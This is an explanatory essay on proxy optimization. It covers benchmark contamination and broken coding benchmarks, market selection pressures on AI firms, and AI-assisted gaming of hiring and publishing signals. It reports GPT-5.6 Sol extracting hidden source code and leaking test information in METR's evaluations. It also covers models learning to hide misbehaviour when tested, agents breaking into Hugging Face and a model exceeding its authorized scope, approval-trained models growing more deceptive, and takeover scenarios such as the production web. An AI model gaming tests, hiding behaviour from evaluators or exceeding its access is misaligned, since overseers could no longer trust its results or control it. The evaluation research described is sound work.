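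Other evidence suggests that leading commercial models have memorized some benchmark questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to supply it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly written ones. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong option from the question alone, so success suggests that the model has seen the question before.

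Score gains from memorizing test problems may not last. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately trained small models on maths problems from a test set. The resulting gains were fragile. They depended on the length of the solution and the randomness of the model's output, and further training on fresh data weakened them. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones.

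Some developers screen their training data for benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for exact matches, near copies and similar meaning. Such screening can remove leaked questions, but models still benefit from practising on the same type of task.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

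SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Developers reported scores on it with most major releases until OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that they stop. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

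OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody asked for. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

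OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. In a separate analysis, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, and linked that parameter to a later version of the software.

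A bad test lowers the score of a model that solves the problem as described, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass anyway. A small lead near the top of the table may therefore reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents working under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249.

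A score of 80.3% means the top model passed about 587 tasks. If only 482 to 531 tasks are sound, at least 56 of the tasks it passed must be broken. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete work passes, but by either count there are too few of these to account for all the passes on broken tasks. So the model must also have met some requirements that were missing or wrong in its instructions. It may have remembered them, guessed them, or inferred them from the surrounding code.

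### A score that depends on how cheating counts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests.

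| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because the cheating affected several of the long tasks that provide the most information. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on those tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

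METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models. Here human judgement kept people from taking a misleading score at face value. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the post before publication, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

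### What automated research changes

If AI agents design and run experiments, the outer loop can run many more trials in the same time. Suppose a team tests 30 ideas a month and its agents could test 3,000. If all the ideas were equally good, the luckiest result would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high with 30 trials and 3.5 with 3,000. A larger test set would offset this modest increase.

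Rare flaws in the test are a greater concern. If one idea in a thousand happens to exploit a bug in the scoring, 30 trials have a 3% chance of including such an idea, while 3,000 trials have a 95% chance. The bug may give that idea the top score, and the agents would then build on it, perhaps without noticing the bug.

An agent can also look for flaws deliberately, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. *BAITBENCH* measures this tendency by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. It also warns that querying the same test data repeatedly can leak information about the answers, and fast automated experiments make it easy to run many such queries.

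How much this speeds up the field depends on how much of the work agents can do. METR did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. People still check many results, but if agents produce a hundred times as many, people can examine only a small share of them. Agents can also help check them. OpenAI says models now make it practical to find benchmark faults that were once too expensive to look for, although its human reviewers still found more broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro than its agents did.

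### Selecting models that look safe

Developers also test models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and may train a model further if it fails. This selects for models that pass the tests, and passing is a proxy for being safe.

Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 78 are safe, 20 misbehave openly and 2 misbehave only when they don't appear to be in a test. If the developer discards every model that fails the test, 80 remain and 2 of them, or 2.5%, are unsafe. If the developer instead retrains the 20 failures until they pass, and this repairs 15 but teaches 5 to hide the behaviour, all 100 pass and 7 of them are unsafe. Both procedures make the group safer, but retraining leaves more unsafe models that pass the test.

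*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares such concealment to camouflage, which animals evolve under pressure from predators without intending to. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and it praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, which could have taught it to hide its intentions. If later models showed much less bad behaviour, METR would similarly worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It could not settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

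A model that recognizes a test could behave well in it and differently in real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, says a model might become suspicious because the task seems unusual or because the surroundings look artificial. An unusual task matters less if it also comes up in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. Artificial surroundings are a bigger problem because they exist only in the test. To separate the two causes, the institute collected records of models doing real work.

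Safety scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety. A model that knows more facts will probably do better on a test of truthful answers, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. Presenting such a gain as progress on safety is sometimes called *safetywashing*.

### How much of the progress is real?

Models can really improve even when their benchmark scores are inflated. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, two of the four base models kept nearly all of their average score after correction for leaked questions. The same researchers tested two coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Each kept about four fifths of its score, and some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder.

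Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results also support a moderate view. Giving every model extra training on the same tasks made the comparison between them fairer. Newer models then no longer outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. But models trained with more computing power still scored higher, and the relationship between computing power and scores became more regular.

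*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise argues that scores remain informative but lose precision as a benchmark ages and more of its questions reach training data. A large gap between two models on a new test is therefore better evidence than a small gap on an old one. Keeping tests private or changing them regularly can slow this decline.

Most of these checks use tasks much like the original ones. Recht and colleagues took their new images from the same sources as the old ones, and the altered coding tasks kept most of the original work. A model that does well on both versions has learned more than the answers to one test, but it may still be of little use for other kinds of tasks.

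The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith are much more sceptical in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that contamination, faulty tests and strategic tuning undermine benchmark scores as evidence of general abilities. Among other evidence, they note that models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was new, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, though they accept that harder tasks explain part of the gap.

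The later results on SWE-bench Pro count against the strongest form of this argument. Suppose the engineers' higher count of 249 broken tasks is right, and the latest top model passed all of them while the earlier one passed none. The earlier model would then have solved 35% of the sound tasks and the later one 70%. Even on these assumptions, which are the least favourable to progress, the pass rate on sound tasks doubled in eight months. Contamination may account for some of that rise, but when OpenAI first examined SWE-bench Pro, it found much less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

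## Does market competition act as an optimizer on AI products and firms?

To stay in business, an AI company has to take in enough money to keep operating. High benchmark scores help it attract customers and investors, but a company with the top score on every benchmark can still run out of money. If the companies that take in enough money grow and others copy them, the market is an optimization process even though nobody runs it.

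### Profit without a plan

Economists often assume that firms maximize profit. The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that no firm could follow this rule in an uncertain world, because each decision has a range of possible outcomes and the decision with the best average outcome may also be the riskiest. He thought economists could manage without the assumption, since profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their managers were trying to do. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, who may all be doing badly.

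Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the traffic would end up there instead, without any traveller changing route.

In his business example, wages rise and no employer adjusts his workforce in response. Firms that already use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, the AI industry could become less cautious without any company lowering its standards, if cautious companies grew more slowly than the rest.

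Some firms survive by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted for decades may likewise owe its survival to chance, and rivals who copy its habits may gain nothing.

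### How fast a successful variant spreads

Alchian compared innovation to mutation, imitation to heredity, and profit to natural selection. For selection to change a market, firms or products must differ in traits that affect their growth, and those traits must carry over when the firms or products expand or when others copy them.

Suppose a more habit-forming chatbot has 1% of the market, and its sales grow 5% faster each quarter than everyone else's. The ratio of its sales to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5% every quarter. It reaches 1 to 1, or half the market, after ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 quarters, which is more than 23 years. With a 50% advantage, the chatbot needs about 11 quarters, or less than three years. Competitors, customers and lawmakers have plenty of time to respond in the first case but very little in the second.

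This calculation assumes that the trait is never lost. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* argues that companies are bad at preserving their own traits because they vary and face selection but cannot replicate. A successful company can open a new division, but the division may lack whatever made the parent successful. This would explain why large differences in efficiency persist and why the best-run firms don't take over one industry after another.

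Even modest losses in copying can cancel a small advantage. If 5% of the chatbot's sales revert to the ordinary kind each quarter, perhaps because new managers redesign it, its market share slowly shrinks despite a 5% advantage, since 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975. With a 50% advantage and the same losses, the chatbot still spreads, but levels off at 85% of the market.

Software doesn't have this problem, because a company can copy a trained model exactly. If models also take over the work of managers, a firm may be able to copy much of its management too. Selection among AI-run firms could then be much stronger than among today's firms.

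The market would still give poor information about why a firm succeeded. The same essay points out that bankruptcy delivers a single yes-or-no result after millions or billions of decisions. So a harmful practice can spread because successful firms happen to use it, even if it contributed nothing to their success.

### Efficient firms can lose

Later economists asked whether markets at least select the firms that are best at making a profit. Blume and Easley (2007) report mixed answers in *Market Competition and Selection*. In one model with fixed prices and the same technology for every firm, profit maximizers reinvest the most and come to dominate. But when prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable way of operating can change as firms grow, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

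Maximizing profit can also endanger the firm itself. In Blume and Easley's model, a firm maximizes the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners. It keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that pays out less and saves more may survive longer.

Outside funding further weakens the link between profit and survival. A firm that loses money can continue if investors wrongly expect it to succeed and still have money to invest. Blume and Easley find that markets don't always drive out such investors. When people cannot trade against every risk, optimists may push asset prices so high that investors with accurate beliefs choose to spend more now and save less, and so lose their share of the wealth over time.

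Many AI companies rely on outside investment, so the market selects among them partly by what investors believe about their future profits. Those beliefs are a proxy for actual profits, which are themselves a proxy for whether the product benefits people.

### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

Economic theory does not settle which traits help an AI product win. El and Zou tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that audiences prefer. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

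For every item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds choosing between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of them preferred. The other, which the researchers call text feedback, also taught it to predict the simulated people's comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

The researchers compared each trained model with its original version in head-to-head contests, where a 50% win rate would be a tie. They then had GPT-4o check the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives their results for text feedback.

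| Task | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Messages with false claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In the sales task, "false claims" means misrepresentation of the product, and in the other two tasks it means disinformation. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the news article gave the number as at least 78. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts rose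 slightly for both models.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in win rate had only a 5.7% relative rise in misrepresentation. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models. Its social media figures both come from Qwen, whose 7.5-point gain came with 188.6% more disinformation, so the share of posts containing it nearly tripled.

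Percentages like these can also come from very few messages. Qwen's largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57.1%, is about five extra pitches out of 1,024. The researchers ran GPT-4o's checks three times, which shows how consistent the checks were but not how much the results would change with other products.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models again became better at winning. Misrepresentation and populism again increased on average, by 18.0% and 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. So training for approval made the models less honest in some cases but not others, depending on the model and on what the audience rewarded.

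In one test, real people compared product descriptions from the original Llama model and the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which closely matches its simulated advantage. But the participants only read descriptions. A real customer could return a case that turned out not to be silicone, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the harm.

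The experiment also left out most of what makes a market a selection process, since no firm grew, went bankrupt or copied a rival. It therefore couldn't show whether dishonest firms would outlast honest ones. The results do show that dishonest messages can win an audience's approval, so a firm that trains on approval may get a dishonest model.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to that question by simulating sellers in an online marketplace with a reputation system. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, almost eliminated deception when sellers faced higher platform fees or heavy debts. In a price war, however, deception was about as common with warrants as with reputation alone. A market can therefore put sellers under severe financial pressure without rewarding deception, but deception seems harder to prevent when sellers compete on price.

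Models trained or run for profit may also compete too little. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites experiments in which language model agents tacitly colluded in repeated auctions, and a classic result that simple pricing algorithms learn to collude from their payoffs alone. Higher profits reinforce whatever pricing produced them, so these algorithms can learn to collude without any plan to cheat customers.

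### The production web

Some researchers think market selection could cause far more harm than misleading shoppers. In a story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines technology companies selling software that can manage staff and recommend profitable decisions. Companies that hand their management over to it move faster, and the others do the same or fall behind. Software then replaces the engineers too, and most of the remaining workers leave with generous retirement packages.

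The automated companies trade with one another in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing until they no longer need anything from outside. Critch calls this network the *production web*. People get cheap goods, so they have trouble proving in court that the companies harm anyone. The companies switch to digital currencies that regulators can't follow, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve human interests. By the time people agree that the companies don't, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

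Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs. The story ends the same way each time because companies that automate more still outcompete those that automate less.

He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to reach the same result no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who stops to look in a shop window will catch up with the others. It can be harder to persuade one person to go elsewhere than to persuade the whole group.

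If competition works like this, making one company's AI safe or shutting that company down may not change the outcome, because another firm would take its place. Critch thinks people need to make individual systems safe, but also to reduce the pressure to compete and find ways for firms to cooperate.

The variations illustrate the concept well, but they are not independent evidence that it applies. Critch wrote all of them, and each assumes that automated firms keep a large advantage and that governments never catch up. The story is also one route to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society step by step.

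### How expensive are human values?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the story in an exchange with Critch. He agreed that competition would push firms to automate, invest and produce as much as possible, but argued that a firm faithful to its shareholders can do all of that and still hand over the proceeds when they ask. Competition in production doesn't determine what people do with the wealth it creates. Christiano therefore asked when and why the firms in the story stop working for their owners.

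Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a firm or a country too little for selection to remove it. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average, while a small group saves 95% and spends the rest on a good life. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller than Christiano estimated, which strengthens his case. The group's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, which leaves it with about 69% of its original share. Its savings rate would have to fall to about 91.5% for the share to halve.

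The argument is weaker if the group spends a fixed share of its total wealth each year. If it spends 5%, while others spend 1% of theirs and still grow 10% richer each year, the economy takes about 97 years to grow 10,000-fold, and the group ends up with about 2% of its original share. It is still more than 180 times richer than at the start, which is plenty if people need a fixed amount of food, land and energy. It may not be enough if they need a large share of the world's resources to defend what they own. Christiano thought that war and insecure property rights were the most obvious ways for such competition to cause harm.

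Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, doubted that governments would do nothing. Powerful states already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and only a few of them would have to agree on a slowdown. He argued that their AI advisers, if honest and competent, would warn leaders in time.

### Critch's answer

Critch replied that the boards of these companies would face a bargaining failure. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks regularly with its board to confirm it is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to make more decisions alone. Other boards do the same. They would all prefer to keep the checks, but none will keep them unless the others do, and they fail to reach an agreement. Each board gives the instruction it prefers given what its rivals are doing, and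 its chief executive follows that instruction, but all the boards lose control.

He also objected to treating AI systems as either aligned with their owners or not, because a system can be slightly off and small errors can build up. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, for example, gives a number very close to zero. This comparison works only if the errors compound and nobody corrects them along the way, and the two researchers disagreed partly about whether that would happen. To Christiano, a system that keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

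Critch's account also gives a weak explanation of why automated firms would cooperate better than their owners. He suggested that production departments in rival countries or companies might reach agreements more easily because their aims are simpler. Christiano pointed out that a firm gives up profit by sharing its discoveries with foreign rivals, so selection should work against it. Critch answered that fast automated negotiators could still strike deals that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies charging each other less. But negotiators that good might also help the boards agree to keep their checks in place.

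The disagreement is partly about how likely people are to fail at bargaining. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Shulman thought that reasonably effective methods for making AI systems honest and helpful to their own users would remove most of the risk. Critch did accept another researcher's summary of the exchange, that his story needs both a failure to align AI systems and a failure to coordinate, and becomes much less plausible if either is missing.

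### Natural selection and selfish AI

In Critch's scenario, company boards knowingly give up control to keep pace with rivals. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection could also change the character of AI systems without anyone intending it. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

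Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also has illegal options. It may seldom use them, but it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable. Other companies then copy the more profitable agent. AI generations could be very short, so Hendrycks expects selection to work much faster on AI systems than on animals.

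*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which develops the same argument, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything. For example, a model that helps researchers build more capable but less understandable successors counts as selfish, because those successors are harder for people to control.

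Breaking the law helps a company only if the gains exceed the penalties. If breaking the law makes it grow 5% faster each quarter, a 5% chance each quarter of being shut down cancels the advantage, by the same calculation as for copying losses. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on weak enforcement, or on agents that are good at avoiding it.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, object that evolution comes in degrees. People deliberately direct much of the development of AI, whereas no one guides which wild animals live or die. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry compares this to domestication. Breeders have made many animals tamer than their wild ancestors, and developers likewise shape AI systems to be cooperative. But he also calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things, in Quillette's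 *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

The comparison with domestication is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will develop a general drive for survival or dominance, as long as people keep control of which systems they copy. It is less reassuring about selection on proxies, because breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the ones they want. For example, OpenAI's staff directed every stage of the GPT-4o update and still released a model that flattered its users.

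### What AI companies did in 2026

Two sets of decisions in 2026 suggest how much competition constrains AI companies. In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

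This resembles the choice that Critch's boards face, because Anthropic gave up a form of restraint that it couldn't count on its rivals to share. The change shows that the company expected pausing alone to harm it, but not how many customers or investors it would actually have lost.

OpenAI later stopped work several times while its competitors continued. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. Anthropic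 had released Claude Opus 5.5 days earlier.

Despite competition, OpenAI was clearly able to stop for weeks and hold back a product. The pauses are weak evidence that it would sacrifice profit for safety, though, because stopping may also have been good for business. Another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits, new restrictions and lost customers, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

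The two companies' decisions are easier to reconcile if a temporary disadvantage matters much less than a permanent one. Suppose two firms each have half the market, and one holds back in a way that lets the other's sales grow 5% faster each quarter. The restrained firm's share falls to 48.8% after one quarter and to about 12% after ten years. A short pause is like the one-quarter case, while Anthropic's old pledge had no time limit and could have required a pause of any length. Even a short pause can matter if the advantage is large enough. If the other firm's sales grew 50% faster each quarter, the restrained firm's share would fall to 40% after one quarter.

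OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). If the pause lasts long enough for customers to start leaving, OpenAI's response will be much better evidence of how strongly competition constrains it.

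## What happens to human metrics when AI makes gaming them cheap?

Employers, journals and universities also select people by proxy. An employer reads application letters because it can't observe in advance how well someone will do the job. Universities count papers and citations because reading the research takes longer. People usually know what earns a good score, so these metrics are open to the adversarial variant of the Goodhart effect. Gaming them used to take work, but language models have made much of that work easy.

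### Why a letter was worth reading

Suppose a careful application letter takes a strong candidate 4 hours and a weak one 10, because the strong candidate knows the work and has good examples to draw on. Either would spend up to 6 hours to improve their chance of getting the job. Only the strong candidates write, so the employer can identify them by seeing who wrote. Economists call such a letter a *costly signal*, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's work in 1973. It is informative because the people the employer wants can produce it with less effort than the others.

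Now suppose AI cuts the time needed to write a letter to half an hour for strong candidates and one hour for weak ones, so everyone writes one. If 20 of 100 candidates are strong, the employer used to receive 20 letters, all from strong candidates. It now receives 100, 20 of them from strong candidates, and could do as well by picking candidates at random. The candidates also spend more time in total, 90 hours instead of 80, although each letter takes much less time.

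Strong candidates still need only half as long as weak ones, so the employer could tell them apart again by asking for an application that takes eight times as much work.

| What the employer requires | Cost to a strong candidate | Cost to a weak candidate | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter, without AI | 4 hours | 10 hours | Only strong candidates |
| One letter, with AI | ½ hour | 1 hour | Everyone |
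| Eight times the work, with AI | 4 hours | 8 hours | Only strong candidates |

Strong candidates then spend as much time as they did before AI. If AI made such requirements equally hard for weak and strong candidates to meet, none of them could separate the two groups.

*How Wasteful is Signaling?*, by the economists Frankel and Kartik, gives a formula for the share of the surplus that signalling uses up when it separates people by quality. In a common class of models, the share is B/(B + S), where B measures how steeply the reward rises with perceived quality and S measures how steeply the cost advantage rises with actual quality. If both are 1, signalling uses up half the surplus. If AI cuts S to a quarter and B stays the same, signalling uses up 80%. The formula doesn't include the general cost of the signal, so a tool that halves everyone's costs leaves the share unchanged.

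### Muddled information

The letter in this example is informative only because it takes effort to write. Other metrics would be informative even if nobody tried to influence them. Citations, for instance, would still be some evidence of a paper's usefulness if no career depended on them. *Muddled Information* (2019), also by Frankel and Kartik, models such metrics. Each person has a *natural action*, the score they would get if nothing depended on it, and a *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can raise it. When the stakes rise or gaming becomes easier, observers learn more from the score about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

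*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) contains a version simple enough to calculate. A decision-maker gives each point of a person's score a weight β. Someone with gaming ability γ can add b points at a cost of b²/(2mγ), where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. They add points until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens at b = mβγ. Their score is therefore

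x = η + mβγ,

where η is their natural action.

Suppose η and γ are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Natural actions then account for a share 1/(1 + m²β²) of the variation in scores, which is also the best weight to put on a score, given how people are behaving. But people respond to the weight, so if the decision-maker keeps adjusting it, the weight can settle only where β = 1/(1 + m²β²). With m = 1, the weight is 0.68 and natural actions account for 68% of the variation. If AI makes manipulation ten times easier, so that m = 10, the weight falls to 0.2 and the share to 20%.

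In this model, gaming muddles scores only because people differ in how well they do it. If everyone had the same γ, gaming would raise all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. So an AI tool that made everyone equally good at gaming would destroy the signal in the letter example, but it could make a muddled score more accurate, provided scores didn't bunch up at a maximum. A larger m does damage in the calculation because it also magnifies the differences between people.

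*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) studies how an employer should hire as those differences grow. The employer observes an applicant's record but not some other qualities that matter for the job, and applicants can exaggerate those qualities in letters or take-home assignments. Qian and Yu prove that as applicants with equally good records differ more in their ability to manipulate, the best hiring rule gets closer and closer to ignoring the letters and assignments. They consider every possible rule, including those that use lotteries, and define the best as the one that is best for employers and applicants together, counting the effort applicants spend on manipulation.

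The proof assumes that, among applicants with equal records, skill at manipulation is unrelated to the hidden qualities. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and weaker applicants most, so the assumption may not always hold.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal for a particular job with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

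In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model rate proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether the writer had engaged with the details of the job. They also measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the application.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
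|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered, per job | About 12 | About 17 |
| Average rating of proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a proposal rated one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |

The two "after" figures in the last rows cover only jobs posted from late March 2024.

Before ChatGPT, proposals that took freelancers longer to write received higher ratings, and the freelancers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with five stars if hired. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so even very little effort had made the proposals informative. After ChatGPT, ratings no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish with five stars. Among proposals written with the website's own tool, those that took longer received lower ratings.

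The table shows two separate effects. Applications per job more than doubled, and the share that employers considered fell by about 14 percentage points, so a good application was more likely to go unread even if its contents were still informative. The proposals that employers did read also became less informative. Galdin and Silbert can't attribute all of the change to proposals becoming easier to write, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers outsource and how productive freelancers are.

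To isolate the effect of lost signals, they built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals became useless as signals. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because abler freelancers tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for worse hires, and the total benefit to employers and freelancers fell by only 1%. Nobody has observed a shift of this size in who gets the work.

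In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the launch of the writing tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had written the most generic letters gained most from access. The link between tailoring and employer replies then weakened by 52%, starting in the first month.

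The link also weakened by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some of those writers may have used other AI systems, but those who wrote their own letters probably got less credit for the work because employers couldn't tell their letters from AI-written ones.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages, or the number of jobs freelancers completed, though they call this result preliminary. It counts against any claim that the market stopped working, and is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which who gets hired changes much more than the total benefit does.

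The freelancers wanted to win the job. They submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing, but neither study's findings depend on the tool itself having tried to get anyone hired. Employers had rewarded tailored letters for years before the website offered the tool, so demand for such letters already existed.

### Papers that sound better than they are

Researchers have similar reasons to produce more papers and make them sound impressive. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or alongside formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on abstracts from before 2023 and GPT-3.5 rewrites of them. They counted an author as a language model user from the first paper the detector flagged.

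Compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using AI, AI users later posted 36% more papers in the repository for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in biology, and 60% more in the social sciences and law. The increase was generally largest for authors with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language. AI may remove an unfair disadvantage by making it easier for them to write good English, and it would be a mistake to call that gaming.

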